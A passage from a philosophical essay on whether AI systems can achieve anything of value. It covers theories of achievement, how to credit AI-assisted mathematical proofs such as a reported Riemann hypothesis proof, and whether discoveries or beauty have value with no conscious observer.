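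One condition for an achievement is difficulty. A helicopter passenger reaches the same summit as a climber but has achieved nothing. Tying a shoelace is no achievement for most people, but it can be one for a man with one arm. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bradford understands difficulty as effort. She rejects the idea that complexity alone can make a task difficult, because speaking one's native language is extremely complex but takes a fluent speaker no effort.

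The other condition is competence. Someone who struggles towards a goal while hopelessly confused about what they are doing gets no credit if they happen to reach it.

People usually try to avoid difficulty, so it is odd to find value in it. Bradford explains this value with perfectionism, the view that some capacities are deeply characteristic of human beings and that exercising them well is good in itself. Reason is the traditional example, and people exercise it when they act competently. Bradford adds the will, which people exercise most when a task takes effort. She also holds that exercising reason and will together in one activity is worth more than exercising them separately. The philosopher Brett Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, recounts her example of two novelists who write equally good books, one with ease and the other against great obstacles. Bradford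 thinks the second novelist's achievement is more valuable.

A good product adds further value to an achievement, so discovering a cure for cancer is valuable both for the cure and for the discovery itself. On Bradford's view, if artificial successors found all the cures and proved all the theorems without effort, the value of these products would outlast humanity, but the value of achieving them would be lost.

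### Knowing what you are doing

Whether a machine can be competent depends on what competence is. Hasko von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, sets out Bradford's answer, which relies on justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the result. Roughly,

competence = (weight of the justified true beliefs the agent has) / (weight of all the justified true beliefs one could have),

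where a belief weighs more if it covers more of the causal chain. The denominator explains why tying a shoe competently takes less knowledge than building a nanomachine.

Von Kriegstein thinks this formula counts the wrong things. One of Bradford's characters, Rudy, drives well but believes his car runs on AA batteries. Under the formula, learning how the engine works would make him a better driver. Von Kriegstein replies that it would only make him a better mechanic. Rudy's friend Ben has read everything about cars and roads but has never sat in a car, and his many true beliefs don't make him a competent driver.

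Thomas Hurka, whose work Bradford builds on, had proposed a simpler test, which requires a justified belief that we will reach our goal. Von Kriegstein answers with Karl, an excellent philosophy student who is sure he will fail but gets his doctorate anyway. Carla is just as good, but her teachers have always told her that she is bad at philosophy, so she would not even be justified in expecting success. Both achieve something without meeting Hurka's test. Von Kriegstein concludes that these theories have the order of explanation backwards, because Rudy's competence at driving justifies his belief that he will arrive safely.

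Von Kriegstein proposes that someone reaches a goal competently only if their actions make success likely, and only if they act that way for this reason. Bradford had considered a related test, whether the process would reliably produce the product, but rejected it because many real achievements involve luck. She mentions the development of penicillin and a race against many skilled rivals. If ten equally good runners compete, the winner had a one-in-ten chance. Von Kriegstein's "likely" has to be loose enough to include the winner, perhaps by meaning that the winner's running made victory much likelier than it would otherwise have been.

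Von Kriegstein's condition looks easier for an AI to meet than Bradford's, because it is fairly easy to find out whether a machine's actions make success likely, but hard to attribute beliefs to it. This comparison may not hold once we ask what it means for a machine to act for a reason.

### AlphaGo's win

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be brilliant.

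Phillip Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* (2023) that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford defines it. Systems like AlphaGo often succeed in novel and insightful ways that even their designers cannot follow, and Kieval credits the win directly to the program. DeepMind's engineers also achieved something, since building AlphaGo was difficult and they knew what they were doing. But they did not win the match, just as a coach does not win a pupil's championship, and none of them could have beaten Lee.

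Kieval then uses this result to challenge Bradford's theory of value, which explains the value of achievements by the exercise of distinctively human capacities. AlphaGo isn't human, so if its win is still an achievement, some achievements may have no value.

Karlan doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything. Learning Go was not difficult for it in any obvious sense, because it could play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds. Competence, in Bradford's sense, requires beliefs and reasons, and most philosophers would deny that a program like AlphaGo has them. Karlan leaves open whether a more sophisticated AI could.

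AlphaGo has a better claim to competence than Karlan allows. It chose its moves largely by estimating how likely each one was to lead to a win. Its moves did make winning likely, and its estimate of that likelihood explains why it played them, which is close to what von Kriegstein requires. A sceptic can still say that the estimate only caused the moves, as a thermostat's reading causes the heating to come on, and was not AlphaGo's *reason* for playing them.

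The case for calling AlphaGo's win an achievement is weaker on difficulty. Beating Lee Sedol is difficult for nearly every Go player, and Bradford allows us to call a task difficult relative to a group even when one member finds it easy. AlphaGo did something difficult in that sense. But the value is supposed to come from an actual exercise of will, and AlphaGo never had to keep going when it would rather have stopped. A gifted player's easy win is also difficult relative to the group without requiring that exercise of will, so the problem is not limited to machines.

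### Ten years or one second

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the problem with two human examples. In the first, a violin virtuoso plays a nearly impossible piece perfectly and without strain. Bradford can reply that becoming a virtuoso was the achievement and that this performance is nothing special for him. The reviewer then imagines a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration. She hardly practises and makes no effort, so Bradford can't point to an earlier struggle as the achievement. It seems wrong to say that none of her poems is an achievement, but the reviewer is not sure that Bradford can avoid that conclusion.

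A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, would be like this poet in every field. It might prove in one second a theorem that would take a mathematician ten years. Milder cases have already occurred in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, equalled it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results with enough work. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that on July 19, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades.

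Clock time is a poor measure of effort. Ten years of full-time work is about 72 million seconds. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a common but very uncertain guess, the mathematician's brain performs about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations on the theorem. A large enough computer could do the same amount of work in one second. But Bradford cannot count operations as effort, since the brain also performs a huge number of them during fluent speech, which takes little effort. Her account requires an exercise of will, and if effort has to be felt, only a conscious being can make any.

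Someone who accepts the effort view should therefore deny that the one-second proof is an achievement. This is not so strange, since adding 3 and 5 is no achievement for us, though it might be for a creature with a different mind. A superintelligence with a will could still achieve things by attempting harder problems, and mathematics will not run out of them. In any reasonably strong formal system, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. So even fairly short theorems can have proofs too long for a given machine to produce, although most of these theorems would interest nobody.

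The effort view also implies that a superintelligence could make its work more valuable, in one respect, by first switching off half its memory. People do similar things for fun. Bradford takes hobbies like baking your own bread, when better bread is easy to buy, as evidence that we value difficulty for its own sake. I may well be glad that I baked the loaf myself, but hardly anyone who hopes for great science in the future hopes that scientists will find it as hard as possible.

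The answer is different if achievement depends on complexity. In "Games and the Good" (2006), Hurka connects the value of difficult activities partly to their complexity, because they require a person to organize many smaller goals as means to a larger one. On this view, the one-second proof can be as much of an achievement as the ten-year proof, provided that the machine reasoned its way to the proof and didn't look it up. Bradford's objection about fluent speech loses some of its force, since a speaker doesn't deliberately plan the grammar of each sentence, though the inspired poet may not plan much either.

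We could also judge an achievement by the worth of its result. A cure for cancer would be just as welcome if it took one second to find. But by this measure, climbing Everest counts for nothing, and any valuable result reached by luck counts in full.

| Case | Effort | Complexity | Worth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person proves an important theorem in ten years | Achievement | Achievement | Achievement |
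| A superintelligence proves it in one second | None | Achievement, if it reasoned its way there | Achievement |
| A poet writes a great poem in a burst of inspiration | None | Doubtful | Achievement |
| Two climbers reach the top of Everest first | Achievement | Achievement | None |
| Someone stumbles on a cure by pure luck | None | None | Achievement |

Most people would probably credit the poet and the climbers but not the lucky finder, and no single column matches all three judgments. The word "achievement" may cover several things worth having.

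Parfit's second group has little reason to insist on effort. A just worldwide community would be no less just if it came about easily. Sidgwick's man, who preferred a painful truth to a comforting fiction, would not have minded learning that truth quickly. He wanted to know it, which is different from both struggling for it and having a correct document, so a proof produced in one second could satisfy him if somebody understood it.

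### Human nature and other natures

Kieval's challenge also affects Hurka's older theory, from *Perfectionism* (1993), which holds that a good human life develops human nature to a high degree. Hurka counted a property as part of human nature if it is essential to humans and depends on their being living things. The second condition excludes trivial properties we share with stones, such as taking up space. He argued that this leaves our bodily nature and two kinds of rationality, one we use in forming beliefs and one in pursuing aims.

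Hurka did not require these properties to be unique to humans. If uniqueness mattered, discovering rational aliens would make human reasoning less valuable, which is hard to believe. By the same argument, the arrival of a rational AI would not change the value of human thought.

The theory's implications for the AI's own thought are less clear. Software isn't a living thing, so Hurka's definition, applied literally, gives it no nature to develop. We could drop the clause about life and let each kind of being perfect whatever is essential to it. But then a system that exists to sort parcels might perfect its nature by sorting parcels superbly, and a galaxy full of such systems would flourish without any science or art. Someone who values the ideal goods would not accept this as a substitute for humanity's future.

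The obvious fix is to value rationality wherever it occurs. This fits the neutral reading of Parfit, but human nature would then no longer explain why rationality is good, because rationality would be good in itself and humans would be one kind of being that has it. Hurka's later book *The Best Things in Life* (2011) defends knowledge and achievement as goods without deriving them from human nature.

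Someone could reject the neutral reading without appealing to human history by insisting that only the exercise of *human* capacities has value. On this view, a human child whom machines raised on a distant planet, and who had never heard of Earth, could achieve things of value, while a machine that faithfully continued all our sciences could not. I can't see a good reason to accept this. If the machine reasons as the child does, they differ only in biology, and biology is not part of the case for valuing reason.

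### Lee Sedol's lament

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019 and partly blamed AI. He said that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan mostly thinks that superhuman AI does not make human achievements less valuable.

On the most natural interpretation, Lee had lost the chance to be the greatest Go player of all. Karlan replies that rank has little value of its own. If the universe contained only five Go players, all bad, being the greatest of them would hardly matter. If two superb players played a long series of games and one always won narrowly, nearly all the value would be in the games. The same point helps to interpret Parfit's phrase "the highest achievements". Such achievements must matter because of how good they are, since the best work of a mediocre species would also be the highest if no other species existed.

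Karlan also compares AlphaGo to a fighter jet. A jet is faster than Usain Bolt, but nobody thinks less of Bolt for it, because jets are not in his comparison class. The analogy works less well for an artificial successor with beliefs, aims and a will, which would be a competitor in the ordinary sense. The argument about rank is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the winner is made of.

Karlan worries that AI may displace people in some fields, leaving them no chance to achieve anything valuable there. Great achievements are difficult and take a lot of resources, so in an unequal society AI may help those already well placed and make achievement harder for everyone else.

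### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. In the summer of 2026 a research version of Claude tried to prove the conjecture and failed, but Anthropic reported that the model had proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from at least 41.6%.

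On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

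*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An older proof of a similar result, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, but the ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

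There is no readable version of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The written proof is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first gave its length as over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke.

The product, a correct proof and with it the knowledge that the hypothesis is true, is therefore clear enough, but people disagree about whose achievement it is. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge "on this achievement" and did not mention Claude. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the proof checkers, calls it an AI-written proof in *Riemann con leche*. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the event to AlphaGo's 37th move, which gives Claude most of the credit. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) first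 wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge had found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf, then agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and finally admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement.

The example of Rudy the driver suggests a way to divide the credit. Rudy competently moves his car across town without competently moving its pistons. Similarly, Alpöge may have competently brought about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without competently making most of the inferences in it. Alpöge's ignorance of what happens inside Claude would lower his score under Bradford's formula. Von Kriegstein would ask whether Alpöge's choices made success likely and whether he made them for that reason, and Alpöge's account suggests that some of his choices meet both conditions. Claude made most of the inferences. If its work meets the conditions for competence,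 there were two achievers, and if not, a large part of the proof was nobody's achievement.

People get much less credit for a result when they do less to guide the AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Typing a prompt takes little effort, so on the effort view, whoever typed it achieved very little. The model also achieved very little, unless it has a will to exert. The effort came earlier, from the people who built the model and the mathematicians whose work it learned from. The theorems are still true, so someone who cares about products will count hundreds of gains, while someone who cares about effort will find hardly any.

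### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians have had to adopt practical rules before these questions are settled. When an AI system has produced a result, OpenAI lists the company as the paper's author, and Anthropic lists Claude. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses and thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

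Robert Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defends a similar rule for science in general. He argues that AI research agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. This rule is sensible for journals, which need someone to answer questions and correct mistakes, but it doesn't show that the agents achieve nothing. A six-year-old can't take full moral responsibility for a published paper, but if she proved a new theorem, it would be her achievement.

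Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes judging the human contribution to a paper by setting aside everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and giving credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem or creating a new concept. This makes sense as a measure of what a person has added to mathematics, but not as a measure of achievement. It would give climbers no credit for reaching the summit of Everest, because a helicopter can get there too. The credit a person receives would also shrink whenever the tools improved, even though the person's work hadn't changed.

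A further dispute concerns people whose work the AI used. Before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the result used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Rumours about the proof's origins had already spread among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. Whether or not the allegations are true, finding a promising route is often the hardest part of a proof, and readers can't tell from the finished proof who found it. Great theorems have usually drawn on several generations of work, but earlier contributors could at least expect whoever finished the proof to know whose work it used.

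### What is left to understand

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners think that a contest over who solves famous problems misses the purpose of mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then simplify and teach until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies can now produce solutions very quickly without the insight, and the signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false verdicts will damage the field.

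The Riemann proof, which came ten weeks later, fits their description well. Persiflage observes that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, and that this is clearly no longer true. The number theorist Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Persiflage disagrees, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away, and ends the post by announcing that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

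Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills thousands of pages by many authors, is already more than any one person can absorb. If a community can understand that proof, a community might come to understand Claude's. This is a fair reply about length, but people wrote each part of the classification and understood it when they wrote it, whereas most of the 60,000 pages have not yet been understood by anyone.

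The medallists' position combines two ideas that have different consequences for Parfit's argument. If the goal is that *somebody* should understand the structure of numbers, an AI that understood its own proof would achieve it, and could continue to do so after human extinction. But the signatories also want to protect a "human transmission chain between mathematicians", which no successor could preserve by understanding things on its own. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász comes closer to the first idea in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, but he thinks the goal should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether humans or AI systems make the discoveries.

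While people are still here, the Riemann proof gives them several new things to achieve, although nobody can now be the first to prove the hypothesis. Understanding the proof will be difficult and will take great competence, so on Bradford's account it will be an achievement, as would finding a shorter proof by a different route. Alessandro Masullo, who has an unfinished 940-page draft of his own, would deserve praise for completing it, as Persiflage says, even though he would come second. These opportunities may not be evenly spread. Persiflage cannot tell how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill and how much reflects access to better models and more computing power, the inequality that Karlan worries about. AI systems may also be better than people at simplifying and explaining the proof. A mathematician who learned it from them would still have had to understand it, despite discovering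 nothing.

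## Whether achievements have value without anyone conscious of them

Nobody yet understands most of the 60,000 pages of the Riemann proof. If humanity died out tomorrow and the files survived, the proof would still be correct, but perhaps no one would ever be aware of it again. The achievements argument depends heavily on whether such a proof would still have value, because artificial successors might go on making discoveries for a billion years without phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). Moral philosophers were already arguing about value without consciousness in Sidgwick's time, though their usual example was beauty.

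### Sidgwick on beauty and knowledge

Sidgwick considered the lasting results that people commonly call good, other than the qualities of human beings, and found none that seemed good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He claimed that no one would think it rational to make nature more beautiful if nobody could ever look at it. People who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, which does not require beauty to exist apart from minds. Knowledge can exist only in a mind, though Sidgwick allowed that someone may care about its growth without caring who has it, which is close to the neutral reading of Parfit.

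He concluded that any ultimate good other than happiness must be some excellence of *human* existence. His reasons for this restriction were mostly practical. Nobody wanted to perfect animals for their own sake, theologians shrank from the idea of improving God, and the effects of our actions on other intelligences were not yet a subject for scientific discussion, though they are now.

Sidgwick also thought that the processes that keep a body alive, regarded merely as movements of particles, are neither good nor bad, and that it would be pointless to want them to last longer. Even human organisms that existed forever would not be desirable in themselves. People want to survive because they expect to be conscious, and expect that consciousness to be worth having. The same reasoning applies to electric currents in a computer, however clever the computer is.

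Sidgwick then took a further step that Parfit's second group cannot accept. He thought that if someone knows a truth, and we set aside the feeling that comes with knowing it and the fact that the belief is true, the remaining mental act is "quite neutral in respect of desirability". In his view, the mind's relation to the truth also has no value by itself, just as a material object has none when no one is conscious of it. He inferred that all the value lies in the feeling, and so in happiness. Someone who believes in ideal goods therefore needs a way to agree that knowledge requires a conscious mind without agreeing that only happiness matters.

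### Moore's two worlds

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked Sidgwick's passage about beauty in the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". He stipulated that no human being had ever seen either world or ever could. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. If we had to choose between them and could do nothing better, he thought we would have a duty to produce the beautiful one. He thought that people who could enjoy it would make it better still, but that its mere existence would add some value.

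If Moore is right about even this one extreme case, Sidgwick's principle is false. But the case is less clear than it looks, because Moore removed only the human observers, and we also have to remove animals and any extraterrestrial observers. Readers can compare the two worlds only by picturing them, so they may be reacting to what they picture rather than to a world nobody sees. Moore also suggested, in *The Ideal*, the sixth chapter of the same book, that a beautiful thing is one "of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself". On that definition, calling the unseen world beautiful means that it would be good for someone to admire it, and it is hard to see why this should make the world good if nobody ever does.

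Moore soon conceded most of Sidgwick's point. He wrote that Sidgwick was right to the extent that unseen beauty has value "so small as to be negligible" in comparison with the consciousness of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he allowed in the same chapter that unseen beauty may have no value. By 1912, in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of *Ethics*, it seemed to him that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

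He never conceded that only happiness is good, and his reason is useful to a believer in ideal goods. Sidgwick had looked at a valuable whole, found that one part had no value alone, and given all the value to the other part. Moore replied that the other part may be just as worthless alone. He asked whether a universe that contained the consciousness of pleasure, and absolutely nothing else, would be a very good thing, and thought the answer was plainly no. Some wholes are organic, meaning that their value can differ from the sum of the values that their parts would have separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his principle, if two parts have values *a* and *b* on their own, and the whole they form has a further value *c* as a whole, the total is

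*a* + *b* + *c*.

Moore's favourite examples were beauty and friendship, but the formula also applies to proofs. Let *a* be the value of a correct proof that nobody understands, and *b* the value of the thrill of insight without any real insight, which a crank might feel. The remaining term, *c*, is the value that exists only when someone understands a correct proof. A believer in ideal goods can hold that *a* and *b* are close to zero and *c* is enormous. On that view, nearly all the value of science depends on consciousness, but little of it comes from happiness.

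Moore had a separate argument that the truth matters. He imagined a universe in which one person spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of it unreal. He thought this universe would be much worse than one in which the scenery and company were real, partly just because the person's beliefs would be false. He held that knowledge has little or no value by itself but is an essential part of the highest goods.

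Joshua Shepherd, a philosopher who disagrees with Moore about where value lies, reads him as placing goodness in the world and treating consciousness mainly as our access to it. If that were Moore's whole view, a lost proof would still exist and still be good, as a buried statue would. Moore's remark that unseen beauty is negligible does not fit this reading well.

### Robots as insurance

Unconscious discovery is now a practical possibility as well as a thought experiment. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) ask what people should do if a slow disaster, such as climate change or a series of incurable viruses, made extinction unavoidable. They propose building humanoid robots to outlive us. Some would copy particular people, as the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* learns to imitate a sick girl. Others would combine typical human traits with traits chosen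 by an algorithm. Lavazza and Vilaça would prefer human survival to robot successors, and conscious robots to unconscious ones, but they think even unconscious robots would be worth making.

This is surprising, because they also hold that sentient beings are the primary source of value in the universe. They try to reconcile the two claims by listing things that unconscious robots could do. The robots might behave morally without moral motives, for example by accepting damage for another's sake. They might restart life from chemicals, or steer the evolution of simple organisms towards humanlike beings. They might keep human knowledge as a gift for extraterrestrials who came to Earth. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that the robots would have a new, "intermediate" kind of value, more than instrumental but less than intrinsic. They admit that the philosophers Guy Kahane and Peter Singer, on whose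 work they draw, would probably call it purely instrumental.

Kahane and Singer would have a good case, because restarting life is worthwhile if some of the new creatures can feel, and a gift is worthwhile if someone comes to receive it. Lavazza and Vilaça make one claim that does not depend on later conscious beings. They count the advancement of knowledge as a source of value besides sentience, and think unconscious machines could probably advance it more effectively than people. They do not explain why such knowledge would be good if no one was ever aware of it.

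In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler (2024) calls the plan to create AI successors an insurance policy and asks what it would preserve. He imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and their equivalents in science, morality and culture. They advance every field, and some of them interact, but no conscious observer notices any of it. Erler doubts that such a world would have much value.

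The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar world in *Superintelligence* (2014). If digital minds competed for work, he suggested, efficient specialised modules might gradually replace whole minds until nothing conscious remained in the economy. The resulting society would have astonishing technology but nobody to benefit from it, which Bostrom compared to a Disneyland without children. A believer in ideal goods could reply that science has value whether or not anyone benefits from it. That reply is harder to make to Erler's version, because he grants the machines great science and great art and removes only the awareness of them.

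Erler also asks whether we would want many extra years of life if we spent them like a sleepwalker, utterly unaware of what we were doing. We might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano brilliantly or even finish an otherwise unfinished novel, though nobody, including us, would ever consciously read it. Erler thinks few of us would want to go on living in this condition. He allows that knowledge, excellence, virtue and relationships may be good for reasons beyond how they feel, but doubts that they have *substantial* value without any experience. The test is also relevant to Lavazza and Vilaça's suggestion that a successor might be psychologically continuous with a particular person.

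We can refuse the sleepwalking years for reasons that have little to do with achievement. Most people would hate to lose control of their bodies, and what I want for myself is a separate question from whether the world would be better with another great novel. Erler's stipulation that nobody will ever read the novel is more revealing, because without it many novelists might accept. A dying writer who could finish her last book in her sleep, and knew that people would read it for centuries, would have an excellent reason to do so.

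Lavazza and Vilaça concede much of what was disputed in their reply to Erler, *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024). They agree that a "zombie" AI, which carries out orders without consciousness, would not preserve the value that humans have. They now say that the successors' value would be "oriented towards" preserving human heritage and creating new forms of life that could become conscious. They also suggest hybrid successors that combine electronics with brain organoids, small brain models grown from human cells, but it is uncertain whether these hybrids would be conscious either.

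Another commentator, Walter Glannon, asked whether creating successors could produce any value. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answer that unconscious successors could have instrumental value by working towards making new conscious beings and by serving as active witnesses to the valuable things humans did. But a witness that experiences nothing is hard to distinguish from a recording, and we don't normally think that security cameras add to the value of what they film. Glannon also asked whether machines that could not go wrong would be superior to fallible people. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that successors acting freely in a changed environment would make mistakes too.

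### A proof that nobody reads

These arguments leave three possible positions on what an achievement needs in order to have final value:

- **The achiever must be conscious.** An unconscious process cannot achieve anything of value, whoever admires the result.
- **An audience is enough.** Some conscious being must appreciate the result, but it need not be the one who produced it.
- **Neither is needed.** A great result is good even if nobody is ever conscious of it.

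| Case | Achiever must be conscious | Audience is enough | Neither is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician finds a proof, understands it and burns her notes | Valuable | Valuable, since she was her own audience | Valuable |
| An unconscious machine finds a proof and people study it | The machine's work is not valuable, but the people's understanding may be | Valuable | Valuable |
| An unconscious machine finds a proof that nobody ever reads | Not valuable | Not valuable | Valuable |

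Anyone who thinks that neither an achiever nor an audience has to be conscious must explain what the unread proof adds to the world. The theorem was already true, so the machine has added only a long string of symbols. A very simple program could list every possible string in order of length and keep those that pass a proof checker. With unlimited time and memory, it would eventually print a proof of every theorem that can be proved in the checker's formal system. If unread proofs had great value in themselves, we could make a dead galaxy wonderful by leaving this program running, which few people will believe.

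A defender could reply that the program has no understanding, whereas an advanced successor would connect its theorems, choose the important ones and use them in further work. This reply has some force, since many people would prefer a lifeless galaxy where machines work out the laws of nature to one where they sort gravel, just as Moore preferred the beautiful world. But that preference is mild, and Parfit's second group thinks that the highest achievements matter *most*. If unconscious science has as little value as Moore came to think unseen beauty has, unconscious successors could match all of humanity's highest future achievements and still make up for very little of the loss.

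Requiring the achiever to be conscious seems too strong as a view about all the value in art and science. If historians discovered that Bach had composed the Mass in B minor while sleepwalking, it would be no less worth hearing. Bach's own experience of making it would be missing, and on Bradford's account, if effort has to be felt, composing it would lose most of its value. But people who want great music and deep knowledge in the future mainly want someone to hear the music and have the knowledge. The audience position is therefore the best fit for Parfit's second group. It also fits Moore, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saw no separate value in creating beauty or in achievement of any kind, and found the great goods in appreciation and love.

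Anyone who holds that achievements need a conscious audience to have value must still say what the audience has to understand. Millions of people could know that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved without understanding the proof. If the value lies in understanding the argument, it is limited by how much people can read. A person reading ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to finish a 60,000-page proof. If unconscious machines produced one proof of that length every day, it would take 6,000 full-time readers at that pace for each proof to be read once. Most of what such machines discovered would go unappreciated even if humanity survived.

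It is also odd, though not absurd, that extraterrestrials who found the archive after a hundred million years would give it value that it had lacked until then. A poem sealed in a jar would likewise lack value until somebody opened the jar. In the meantime, the archive would be worth keeping for possible readers, much as Lavazza and Vilaça suggest, but its worth would depend on the chance that someone came.

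Unlike science and art, a wholly just worldwide community is good largely because of how its members fare rather than because others can appreciate it. Sidgwick thought it paradoxical to call any social order desirable if we were certain that it had no tendency to promote happiness. Someone who values fair treatment for its own sake would find this too strong, but even fair treatment usually matters because somebody can be wronged. If the members of a society feel nothing, it is doubtful that dividing electricity fairly among them is a moral achievement, and admiration from extraterrestrials would not make it one. So unconscious successors might leave behind excellent science for someone else to appreciate, but they probably could not achieve the moral progress that Parfit hoped for.

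### Whether AI systems are conscious

All this would matter less if we knew that advanced AI systems would be conscious. Researchers disagree, largely because they disagree about what consciousness depends on. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort the main theories by the level at which each locates the basis of consciousness: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. A language model that carries out the right computations might be conscious if consciousness depends on computation, but not if it requires a living body. Chandaria and colleagues then combine a person's confidence in each level with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, different assumptions give a probability of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn that this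 range reflects the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used 206 indicators, many of them rated by experts, and weighed them according to 13 views of consciousness. They found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. It was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The same method strongly favoured consciousness in chickens, so it rates chickens as more likely to have experiences than 2024 language models, even though they are far less able to read a proof. AI systems have improved enormously since 2024, so the finding about language models may be out of date.

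Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, accept that language models imitate thought and feeling very skilfully, but argue that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence alone is not enough for experience. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, thinks growing evidence means we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are conscious. These positions are closer than they sound, because a possibility we shouldn't dismiss may still be unlikely. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious", and suspects that people use such statements as shorthand for moral attitudes.

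Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes experiments that try to measure introspection by injecting "thoughts" directly into language models. If a model can accurately report what researchers have injected, it has some access to its own internal states. This would count in favour of consciousness on theories that tie experience to self-monitoring, but reporting an internal state is not enough to show consciousness, since a car can also display how much fuel is in its tank.

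The achievements argument concerns future systems that could do better science than we can. Chandaria and colleagues point out that general intelligence seems to require many of the computational features that theorists associate with consciousness. If they are right, and if computation is what matters for consciousness, the successors most capable of great achievements would also be the most likely to be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues describe this as the most speculative part of their work. The idea is compatible with the sceptics' claim that intelligence is not enough for consciousness, and Anil Seth is an author of both papers.

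### Acting under uncertainty

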